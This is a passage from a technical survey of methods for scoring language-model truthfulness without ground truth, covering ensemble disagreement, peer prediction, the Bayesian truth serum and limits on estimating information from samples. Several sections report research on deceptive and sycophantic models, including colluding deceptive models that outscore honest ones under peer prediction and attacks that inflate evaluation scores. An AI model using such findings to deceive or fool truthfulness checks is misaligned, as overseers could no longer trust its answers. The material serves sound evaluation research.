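Ensembles that take less compute to train show less disagreement. According to the fitted formula, training one model halfway and then continuing in several separate runs loses about 63% of the disagreement of fully separate runs. Ensembles that start from a shared model about 60% of the way through training, and then train only small add-on modules, had a quarter to a half of the disagreement of full continuations from the same point. Penalizing models for agreeing with one another increased the visible part, but mostly by making the individual models worse.

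Disagreement can still be useful for ranking. For the larger public models, it was better than entropy at predicting where a model's distance was greatest. The test required a distance for each passage, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger model as the reference, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for the Qwen family. Errors the larger model shared with the smaller ones would have counted as correct predictions.

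### An upper bound on disagreement

An upper bound on the distance would be more useful than any of these lower bounds, because it would limit the rate of false answers. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound, but on a different quantity.

They imagine many plausible versions of one large model, which differ slightly in their parameters. Let T be the average of the versions' distributions. The quantity that they call epistemic uncertainty is the average KL divergence of a version from T, which measures how much the versions disagree. Let M be the average distribution of several small models trained to imitate the large one, a technique called *distillation*. Then

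average D(version‖M) = disagreement among versions + D(T‖M)

Since D(T‖M) can't be negative, the left-hand side is an upper bound on the disagreement. For example, suppose one version answers "cortisol" 90% of the time and "melatonin" 10%, another has the proportions reversed, and M is a 60/40 split. The disagreement is 0.368 and the bound is 0.388. But the right answer is "insulin", which neither version gives, so the distance D(P‖Q) is infinite for both. The reference P doesn't appear in the theorem, and bounding the disagreement doesn't limit the error that the versions share.

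Computing the bound also requires running several versions of the large model, which Park and colleagues want to avoid. Their practical score replaces these versions with the small models and averages each small model's KL divergence from T. This average is no longer an upper bound even on disagreement. If every small model learned T perfectly, the score would be 0 while the versions of the large model still disagreed by 0.368. Park and colleagues saw something similar in practice when small models that started from different parameters but trained on the same data became nearly identical. Training each on a separate part of the data prevented this.

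In their experiments, the large model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and they made three versions of it by adding random noise to its parameters. Training the small models on separate data reduced the typical error in estimating the versions' disagreement from 0.327 to 0.204. But this improvement didn't help to detect wrong answers to GSM8K problems. The AUROC was 0.784 with the trained small models and 0.785 with untrained ones.

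### An ideally prompted copy of the same model

Bakman and colleagues use the model as its own stand-in, but with the best possible prompt. This prompt is the fixed text that, placed before every question, would bring the model closest to the true distribution on average. They prove an upper bound on the distance between the model with this prompt and the model without it.

Just before a language model outputs a token, it has computed a list of numbers called the final *hidden state*. A fixed table of numbers, W, turns the hidden state into one score per token, and the scores determine the probabilities. The ideal copy has the same W but a different hidden state, because its prompt is different. If h is the model's hidden state and h* is the ideal copy's, then for each token

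D(ideal copy‖model) ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

Here ‖h* − h‖ is the straight-line distance between the two hidden states, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a distance.

The factor of 2 comes from how the model turns scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The logarithm of the ratio of the copy's probability to the model's is therefore the change in the token's score minus the change in the logarithm of the sum. Moving from h to h* changes each score by at most ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖, and the logarithm of the sum can't change by more than the largest change in a score. The log ratio therefore has a magnitude of at most 2 × ‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖.

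The bound can be very loose. In a model with two tokens, where the hidden state is a single number h and the scores are h and −h, ‖W‖ is √2. At h = 0 each token has probability 0.5, and at h* = 1.47 the first has probability 0.95. The KL divergence is 0.495 nats, but the bound is 4.16. No distribution over two tokens can be more than 0.693 nats from an even split, so the bound gives no information here. It also covers only one token, and the bounds for successive tokens add up over a whole answer.

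Even setting aside its looseness, the bound measures the distance to the ideal copy, so it limits falsehood only if that copy is close to the reference. Bakman and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem that prompts can make a transformer compute any computable function. But the theorem shows only that some suitable transformer exists, and the model being scored may not be one. If a model never learned a fact, no general-purpose prompt is likely to supply it. The ideal copy may then give the same false answer as the model, and the distance between them would be zero.

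The assumption is more plausible for the task Bakman and colleagues chose, answering questions about a supplied document, because the document contains the information and a better prompt could make the model use it.

### From a proven bound to a fitted score

The ideal copy's hidden state h* is unknown because finding the best prompt would require searching through every possible text. Bakman and colleagues replace the distance ‖h* − h‖ in several steps to get a usable score.

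They first write each hidden state as a sum of *features*, directions that may correspond to a meaningful property of the text. This is exact if the sum includes enough directions. They then keep only the three features they expect to matter: whether the model relies on the document, whether it understands the document, and whether it is honest. Nothing limits the size of the dropped terms, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

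Each direction comes from running the model on the same answers with two contrasting prompts and taking the main direction in which the hidden states differ. For honesty, one prompt is an instruction to be honest and the other is an instruction to lie. For understanding, the prompts differ in their documents, one of which has the correct answer added at the end.

In the last step, Bakman and colleagues replace the ideal copy's unknown feature values by assuming that each is a fixed multiple of the model's own value. They choose the three multipliers that best predict which of 256 labelled answers are correct, and use the same labels to choose which layer of the network supplies each feature. The final score is a small error detector, a weighted sum of three measurements with weights learned from these labels. Its values have no guaranteed relation to the distance in the theorem.

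The new score works well as a detector. The table compares its prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, with those of semantic entropy and SAPLMA, an earlier method that trains a classifier directly on hidden states. Here SAPLMA uses the same 256 labels as the new score.

| Model and questions | Feature score | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qasper | 0.649 | 0.427 | 0.599 |
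| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.476 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NarrativeQA | 0.597 | 0.519 | 0.473 |
| Mistral 7B, Qasper | 0.597 | 0.516 | 0.444 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.542 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Mistral 7B, NarrativeQA | 0.385 | 0.544 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qasper | 0.585 | 0.414 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.358 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NarrativeQA | 0.510 | 0.475 | 0.451 |

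The feature score beats semantic entropy in eight of the nine rows and needs no extra samples. That comparison isn't quite even, since the feature score uses labels and semantic entropy doesn't, but the score also beats SAPLMA, which does use labels, in seven rows. It held up better than SAPLMA when Bakman and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

The exception is Mistral on NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories. Bakman and colleagues note that 13% of the stories exceed the 32,000 tokens that Mistral can process, which may make its features unreliable. Semantic entropy and SAPLMA both did much better on the same questions, so the errors were still detectable.

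The results for individual features give some reason to doubt that the score measures a gap from an ideal copy. On NarrativeQA, reliance on the document predicted correct answers fairly well for Qwen, with a ratio of 0.480, but for Llama the ratio was −0.169, worse than discarding answers at random. Replacing the chosen features with three random directions still gave a ratio of 0.345 for Llama on Qasper, so part of the score's success there may come from the labels alone. Using 64 labels instead of 256 lowered the ratio on Qasper from 0.585 to 0.411 for Qwen and from 0.595 to 0.383 for Mistral, but hardly changed it for Llama.

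## Can answers be scored by what they reveal about other respondents' answers?

*Peer prediction* scores a respondent by how much its answers reveal about another respondent's answers to the same questions, and neither respondent has to be right. It doesn't compare a stand-in with the reference, whereas a stand-in gives a guarantee only if someone can limit its distance from the reference. Economists developed peer prediction to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check, such as the grades students give one another's essays, and researchers now apply it to language models.

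The simplest method scores a respondent by how often their answers match a peer's. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this encourages people to over-report the common answer. If 90% of a peer's answers are "yes", someone who always says "yes" will match 90% of them without reading the questions. *Correlated agreement* removes this incentive by subtracting the rate at which the respondent's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. Someone who always says "yes" has a 90% match rate whether the questions are the same or different, so their score is 0.

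### Mutual information between respondents

Mutual information is a more general way to discount chance agreement. Let X be one respondent's answer to a randomly chosen question and Y a peer's answer to the same question. The score is I(X;Y), the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the product of their marginal distributions.

A high value is good for the respondent here, although mutual information between a model's own answers was a sign of ignorance. The earlier score held the question fixed, and an informed source's repeated answers to one question should be independent. Peer prediction averages over many questions. Two informed people in separate rooms will both say "insulin" to the diabetes question and both name a faction when asked about the Civil War, so one person's answers reveal a lot about the other's.

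The data-processing inequality shows why garbling an answer can't raise the expected score. Suppose a respondent turns its answer X into a report R by some rule, which may include coin flips. If the respondent has no other information about the peer's answer, R reveals nothing about Y that X doesn't. The information in X therefore splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(R;Y) + what X still reveals about Y once R is known

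The last term is never negative, so I(R;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) whatever the peer does. The inequality concerns averages, so a garbled report can still score higher by luck on a small set of questions.

Suppose half the questions in a yes/no set have the answer "yes", and two respondents each answer correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, and their mutual information is 0.222. A third respondent that answers at random agrees with each of them half the time, and its mutual information with each is 0.

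The table adds other strategies. In every row but the last, the peer is right 90% of the time. The total variation column gives the total variation distance between the actual pairs of answers and independent pairs. The last column is the mutual information between the first respondent's answer and the right answer.

| First respondent | Its accuracy | Agreement with peer | I(X;Y) | Total variation | Information about the truth |
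|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its answer honestly | 90% | 82% | 0.222 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| Flips 20% of its answers at random | 74% | 69% | 0.076 | 0.19 | 0.120 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverts every answer | 10% | 18% | 0.222 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| Copies a source that is right 60% of the time, as does its peer | 60% | 100% | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

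Under one condition, the score does say something about truth. If the two respondents' errors are independent once the right answer is known, then one answer can reveal something about the other only through the right answer. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(X;Y) ≤ information about the truth

so the score is a lower bound on how much the respondent's answers reveal about the right ones. The bound holds in the first five rows. It fails badly in the last row, where the errors aren't independent.

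### Measuring information between texts

Nobody can tabulate the probabilities of all possible pairs of essays. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, estimate the mutual information with a language model instead. For a candidate text x and a peer's text y on the same subject, they compute

ln p(y given x) − ln p(y)

where p is the language model's probability. The difference is large if having x in the prompt makes y much easier to predict. Averaging over many pairs of texts gives the estimate.

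The estimate is better suited to ranking candidates than to measuring information. An imperfect language model makes the average of each term too low, so their difference can be above or below the true mutual information. But ln p(y) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when two candidates are compared. Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a garbled version of a candidate can outscore the original by at most ε, where ε is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the language model's probabilities for y given x and the true ones.

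Two reviews of the same paper also share its topic, which is weak evidence of the quality of either. To reduce this effect, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize all the reviews in a uniform style. In a second version of the score, they also put the paper's abstract in the prompt for both probabilities, so that only information beyond the abstract counted.

Xu and colleagues compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the basic score and 0.48 with the abstract included. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when asked to rate the reviews directly, but its ratings were easier to inflate. On reviews of 300 conference papers, GPT-4o's ratings rose when the researchers added the same meaningless sentences to every review, while the information scores did not. When the researchers replaced real reviews with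 fictitious ones written from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the score that included the abstract fell by 0.57.

The method needs peer texts that contain original human information. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score if it wrote all the peer texts.

### Total variation and the same-source test

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) keep the comparison between actual and independent pairs but measure it with total variation distance instead of KL divergence. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, whereas mutual information has no upper limit when the number of possible answers is unlimited. In the worst case, the sample needed to prove a large value of mutual information grows exponentially with that value. The data-processing inequality holds for both measures, so garbling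 the answers doesn't raise either score.

Total variation is also easy to estimate from below, because every yes/no test provides a lower bound. Robertson and Koyejo show a language model two texts and ask whether they come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is

share of same-source pairs accepted − share of different-source pairs accepted

In the yes/no example, the test could be whether the two answers match. It accepts 82% of pairs from the same question and 50% of pairs from different questions. The difference, 0.32, is the exact total variation. A worse test would only lower the expected score. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text.

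The experiments covered two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and one set of academic peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini responded to each source text under about 30 instructions. Some required a faithful response or only changed the style, while others required distorted facts or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini also ran the same-source test. The AUROC in this study is the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful response and one distorted or low-effort response.

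The AUROC was 0.70–0.77 on the nine translation and summarization datasets but only 0.54 on the peer reviews. When the same model was given the source text and compared the quality of responses, the AUROC was 0.65–0.74 on the nine datasets and 0.48 on the peer reviews.

Robertson and Koyejo then attacked the scores by changing the surface of the texts but not their content. The four attacks changed letter case, altered the formatting, added padding and inserted repeated markers. These AUROCs come from a single summarization dataset:

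| Score | No attack | Range over four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source test | 0.77 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Mutual information from token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Quality judge with the source text | 0.66 | 0.54–0.67 |

The same-source test held up best. But an attacker could also pack a response with details from the source, useful or not, to increase its overlap with other responses. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the attacker is adding shared material instead of garbling an answer. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test such attacks.

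The scores for individual instructions show that an answer can share information with other answers without being true. On news articles, faithful summaries averaged 0.70 and human-written ones 0.64. Summaries that presented the story as a conspiracy theory, with fabricated information, averaged 0.62. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their method measures information shared with peers, "not correctness".

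### Evaluating and training models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction both to compare models and to train them. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. A model's score is the average of

ln p(another model's answer given this model's answer) − ln p(the other model's answer)

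This is the formula from Xu and colleagues with the expert supplying the probabilities. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer and can be much smaller than the models it scores.

The first of the paper's two theorems is a classical result. It assumes that all the models and experts have the same *prior*, or beliefs about how often each combination of answers occurs. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Some other equilibria may give a model the same expected score, but none gives a higher one.

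A shared prior is unrealistic for models trained on different data, so the other theorem lets priors differ, provided that they all come from the same population. With enough models and experts, no model can gain more than ε by abandoning honesty. The required number of each is

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln [(I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ]

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, L₀ limits how much the priors can differ, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For questions with four options, taking I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 1,500 models and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, the same settings give about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used only a handful, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results.

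Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on quality ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge did. Neither method used the correct answers. The questions covered 85 domains.

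Peer prediction also helped tell honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues ran two copies of the same model, one instructed to deceive, and tried 36 combinations of model and expert. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination, and on more than half in nearly all of them. In related tests, judges that rated answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the model was over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it is given because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

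Detecting errors is harder than detecting deliberate deception, because a model can be wrong without trying to deceive. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. These correlations are all low partly because correctness takes only two values.

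Averaging scores and accuracy within each domain gives stronger correlations, but they vary widely between domains. They were 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

### When informative answers are false

The last row of the table of strategies shows how a false answer can earn a high score. Both respondents copy the same source, so they always agree and get the highest mutual information possible for two equally common answers, even though their answers reveal almost nothing about the truth. Language models do share many errors, as the tests on Colombian law and numerical estimates showed.

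Models can agree even when there is no correct answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave several models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. For some pairs of models, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the result. The strings must have influenced both models in similar ways. A mutual-information score would be positive here even though no choice is correct.

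Another problem is that inverting every answer doesn't lower mutual information, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original answers. In the table, the respondent that does this is right only 10% of the time but has the same mutual information as the honest one.

An expert that treats answers as honest can detect one respondent who inverts its answers, but not two who both do. Suppose it assigns an 82% probability to the two noisy respondents agreeing. If both are honest, each scores 0.222 on average. If only the first inverts its answers, the two agree 18% of the time, and the first scores 0.18 ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.82 ln(0.18/0.5) = −0.749. If both invert their answers, they agree 82% of the time and each scores 0.222, the same as if they were honest.

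Qiu and colleagues saw a similar reversal in an experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. A 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deception and gave mixed results only when three of the four models were deceptive.

A respondent can also answer every question correctly and score zero. If the correct answer to every question in a set is "yes", a perfectly informed respondent gives the same answers as one that says "yes" without reading the questions. Because these answers never vary, they have zero mutual information with any peer's answers.

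### The Bayesian truth serum

One reply to popular errors is to reward answers that are more common than people expect. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score for giving answer k is

ln (actual share of k / predicted share of k) + prediction score

The predicted share is a geometric mean of the respondents' predictions. The prediction score is the negative of the KL divergence from the actual shares to the respondent's own prediction, so a perfect prediction gets the maximum score of 0.

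Suppose 65% of respondents say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, 35% say Canberra, and everyone predicts an 80/20 split. The first term is ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.560 for Canberra and ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.208 for Sydney. The correct minority scores higher because Canberra is a more common answer than predicted.

Choosing the answer that is more common than respondents predicted works only if a minority knows the truth and expects most others to get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of language models rarely have such a minority. They tested the rule on five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, collecting 25 answers to each question from each model. The rule didn't consistently beat a single answer, and neither did majority voting or weighting by confidence. Choosing the opposite answer was right 80% of the time on yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set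 of expert-level questions, but was no better than chance on the other question sets.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu reports a smaller loss. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. Liu attributes this partly to the models' shared training data, which means their errors aren't independent. But the truth serum lowered calibration error by 21–32%, so it may be more useful for setting confidence levels than for choosing answers.

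*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum for a narrower purpose, to stop models from changing their answers to agree with the user. The method samples 64 answers to the same question from one model, each with a prediction, and treats the samples as the respondents. The truth-serum score is the training reward.

The researchers prove that, in a large enough group, an answer that copies the user's opinion scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own belief. The group also can't raise the first term of the score by agreeing on another answering rule. Inverting every answer would match honest reporting, but they argue this is unlikely because training starts from a mostly honest model. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with full confidence, each one scores 0. Training then stops changing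 the model, even if the shared answer is false.

In the main test, on 100 true/false questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The same training produced no significant reduction in changed answers for Llama, Qwen or Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The theory may not explain the improvement. Rewarding only the prediction score, which doesn't depend on the answer a response gives, reduced the changes almost as much, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't say why. Rewarding only the first term led the model to give the same answer to nearly everything.

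All 64 answers and predictions come from the model being trained, so the reward never uses the reference P. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results do not bear on correctness and that the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. A model that consistently reports a false belief counts as honest by this standard.

### Removing or avoiding shared errors

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with shared errors more directly. They consider paid workers who copy answers from a language model and so agree without effort. The employer asks a language model the same questions and groups the questions by its answers. The score counts only the agreement between workers that remains within each group. Workers earn about nothing if their copied answers are related only through the answers the employer already has.

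In tests with two sets of human labels, the workers' answers were more strongly related within these groups than the language models' answers were, as long as the employer used the same model as the cheats. Some correlation between the models' answers usually remained. Using the correction to score truthfulness would also have a serious drawback, because it removes credit for the true answers that models share as well as the false ones.

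Another option is to use agreement only where shared errors are rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests this on difficult reasoning problems. It takes 12 solutions from one large Qwen model and selects among them by agreement across different models. On all seven benchmarks, this was more accurate than choosing Qwen's own most common answer, with the largest gain from 36.7% to 56.7%. A formula based on measured quantities, with nothing fitted to the individual benchmarks, predicted the accuracy to within 2.8 percentage points on average. The formula includes a minimum error rate, set by the errors the models share, that agreement can't reduce.

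The mathematics results from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest why the kind of question matters. On problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of all wrong answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 20–63% on the harder AIME contest. Agreement is better evidence of a right answer when the wrong answers are scattered, as they often were on AIME, than when they converge on one mistake.

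## How many samples does a guaranteed score need?

Whether a score uses the mutual information between respondents or between a model's own answers, researchers have to estimate it from a limited sample. The simplest method is the *plug-in estimate*, which treats the frequencies in the sample as the true probabilities. Suppose a researcher samples ten pairs of answers, and all ten first answers differ, as do all ten second answers. Each pair then has a frequency of 0.1, and so does each answer on its own. If the two answers in a pair were independent, each pair would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the plug-in mutual information is ln(0.1/0.01) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

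The result would be the same if the answers were independent. A model that wrote a fresh paragraph each time, ignoring the one before, would score 2.30 on almost every sample of ten pairs, because long texts rarely repeat word for word. Its true mutual information is 0, and its distance from the reference could be 0 too. Mutual information is a proven lower bound on that distance, but an estimate of it can exceed the distance.

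### Why the plug-in estimate is biased

The error starts with the entropy estimate. A sample of N answers contains at most N different ones, so its plug-in entropy can't exceed ln N, however varied the source is. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that plug-in entropy is too low on average for every distribution with more than one answer. With m possible answers and a sample much larger than m, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2N).

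Mutual information is the entropy of the first answer plus the entropy of the second, minus the entropy of the pair. Pairs usually have far more possible values than single answers, so the entropy of the pair is underestimated the most, and subtracting it raises the result. For two independent answers with ten equally likely values each, the estimate is too high by about 0.04 nats with 1,000 pairs and about 0.48 nats with 100. The second error is larger than the true score, 0.368 nats, of a model that picks one of two answers at random and repeats it 90% of the time.

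Repeating the experiment doesn't expose the problem. Until the sample is much larger than the number of possible values, the plug-in estimate has a large bias but a small variance, so several runs will give nearly the same wrong number. Paninski warns that the usual error bars are therefore far too narrow.

The bias can also be downward. If a model picks one of ten answers at random and then always repeats it, the mutual information equals the entropy of a single answer, and the plug-in estimate is too low.

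No correction can remove the bias for every distribution. The probability of a sample of N answers is a product of N answer probabilities. An estimator's average value is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the estimate for that sample. The average is therefore a polynomial in the answer probabilities. Entropy contains logarithms, and no polynomial equals it for every distribution. Paninski uses this argument to prove that neither entropy nor mutual information has an unbiased estimator.

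Even if an estimator of mutual information only has to avoid being too high on average, it must always return 0 if it never returns a negative number. When the answers are independent, the true value is 0, so the estimator's average can be at most 0. Since it is never negative, it must return 0 for every sample that independent answers could produce. Independent answers could produce any sample, so the estimator always returns 0.

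A useful guarantee must therefore allow for occasional failure. Here, a *guaranteed lower bound* is a rule for computing a number from a sample. Whatever the true distributions are, that number must be at or below the true quantity at least 99% of the time.

### A ceiling for KL divergence

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no such rule can reliably return large numbers. Their first theorem holds even when the statistician knows one of the two distributions completely. Suppose the statistician knows the model's distribution Q and has a sample of N answers drawn from the reference P. A guaranteed lower bound on D(Q‖P) will then exceed ln N on at most 4% of such samples, even if the true divergence is infinite.

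The proof compares P with a slightly altered reference, which gives P's answer with probability 1 − 1/N and the model's answer with probability 1/N:

P′ = (1 − 1/N)P + (1/N)Q

Every answer is at least 1/N times as probable under P′ as under Q, so the ratio Q/P′ is at most N and D(Q‖P′) is at most ln N.

Yet P′ is hard to tell from P. A sample of N answers from P′ has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of the substituted answers, and in that case it follows the same distribution as a sample from P. A valid rule may exceed ln N on at most 1% of samples from P′, so it can exceed ln N on at most 4% of samples from P.

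For example, suppose a model always answers "cortisol" to the diabetes question and the reference always answers "insulin", so D(Q‖P) is infinite. After seeing the reference answer "insulin" a hundred times, we still can't rule out that it says "cortisol" 1% of the time, which would put it only −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats from the model. At 99% confidence, we can't rule out a rate of 4.5% either, so the best guaranteed lower bound is 3.1 nats.

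The ceiling depends on which distribution supplies the sample. When Q is known and the sample comes from P, the guaranteed lower bound on D(P‖Q) has no such ceiling. If the model gives "insulin" a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, a hundred reference answers of "insulin" are enough to guarantee that D(P‖Q) is at least 47 nats. This guarantee requires both the model's probabilities and the reference's answers. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) restate the theorem in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* for the case of only N samples from each distribution, and the ceiling is again ln N.

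Some popular estimators had seemed to avoid the problem. One of them, called MINE, relies on a formula that holds for any bounded function f:

D(Q‖P) ≥ average of f under Q − ln(average of e^f under P)

MINE trains a neural network f to make the right-hand side as large as possible, and replaces both averages with averages over samples. The second average is of exponentials, so it can depend almost entirely on answers too rare to appear in the sample, and leaving them out makes the result too high. To be safe, the bound must allow for an unseen answer with probability 1/N, which limits it to ln N. The paper that introduced MINE included a theorem that a moderate number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

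### A ceiling for mutual information

Mutual information is a KL divergence, but the first theorem doesn't fit it naturally, because anyone who knew the full distribution of pairs could also work out the distribution of each answer. McAllester and Stratos therefore use entropy to prove a separate upper limit. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either answer, so any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on each answer's entropy.

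Suppose a distribution has a long tail of rare answers. For a chosen number k, we can alter it by leaving the kN² most likely answers as they are and spreading the remaining probability evenly over another kN² answers. The altered distribution has 2kN² answers, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however large the original entropy was.

Again, a sample can't reliably reveal the change. Under both distributions, every answer outside the top kN² has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). By the birthday problem, a sample of N therefore has only about a 1/(2k) chance of containing any of these answers twice. When none of them repeats, both distributions give the same probabilities for how many answers appear once, how many appear twice, and so on. Entropy doesn't depend on the answers' labels, so these counts contain all the information a sample can give about it.

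With k = 34, the ceiling is 2 ln N + 4.2, which the published theorem rounds up to 2 ln N + 5. The theorem requires at least 50 pairs and holds on at least 96% of samples.

| Samples, N | Ceiling for KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling for mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | theorem doesn't apply |
| 100 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 23.4 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 32.6 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 46.4 |

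Guaranteeing a KL divergence of 50 nats would require about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, samples. Drawing them at a billion per second would take about 160,000 years. Guaranteeing a mutual information of 50 nats would require at least 6 billion pairs, and possibly far more, since the theorem doesn't establish that any method reaches the upper bound.

### Long texts and short answers

The ceiling matters for long texts because information adds up with each token. If a model writes 200 tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each and then repeats the text word for word, the mutual information is 200 nats. No feasible number of samples could guarantee a score above a few dozen nats. A guaranteed score could still serve as a warning, since even 5 nats is a large distance, but it couldn't be used to rank this model above one with a true score of 60 nats.

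Ozair and colleagues respond by replacing the KL divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, the minimum average distance that probability must move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. They used it to train networks on images. The researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between individual outcomes. As a score for truthfulness, the Wasserstein distance would be informative only if that choice put false answers far from true ones.

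For short answers, the ceiling hardly matters. The mutual information between two answers that are each "Royalists" or "Parliamentarians" can't exceed 0.693 nats, far below ln 10. Grouping longer answers by meaning can bring them into this range too. Bias and chance can still distort the score, but a large enough sample overcomes both.

The same-source test that Robertson and Koyejo applied to texts gives one way to bound mutual information from below. For the model that repeats its first answer 90% of the time, the two answers match in 90% of pairs from the same conversation but only 50% of pairs from different conversations. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference of 0.40 means the mutual information is at least 2 × 0.40² = 0.32 nats. The true value is 0.368 nats.

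A finite sample needs a margin for error. The table is based on Hoeffding's inequality with 99% confidence and the assumption that the shares in the sample equal the true ones.

| Pairs of each kind | Guaranteed total variation | Guaranteed mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A sharper inequality would raise these figures somewhat. They don't depend on the number of possible answers, because the test uses only whether two answers match. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reports that methods that measure the variability of a language model's answers typically use only about ten samples per question, partly because generating and classifying the answers is expensive. Ten pairs of each kind guarantee nothing here, even though the dependence is strong.

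### Convergence without a deadline

Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001) show in *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions* that plug-in entropy converges to the true entropy with probability 1 for any distribution over a countable set of answers, even an infinite one. Plug-in mutual information also converges if the entropy of the pair is finite. When the number of possible answers is unlimited, however, this convergence alone does not guarantee that the estimate is reliable at any known sample size.

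They also prove that no estimator of entropy or mutual information, plug-in or otherwise, has a rate of convergence that holds for every distribution. For any estimator and any error bound that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, such as 1/ln N, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the estimator's average error exceeds the bound at infinitely many sample sizes, by arbitrarily large factors.

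The proof uses distributions whose entropy depends on rare blocks of answers. Each block has a small fixed probability, which either belongs entirely to one answer or is spread evenly over a huge number of them. Samples that fall outside a block can't distinguish these two cases. For mutual information, the proof uses pairs of answers that are either identical or independent within a rare block.

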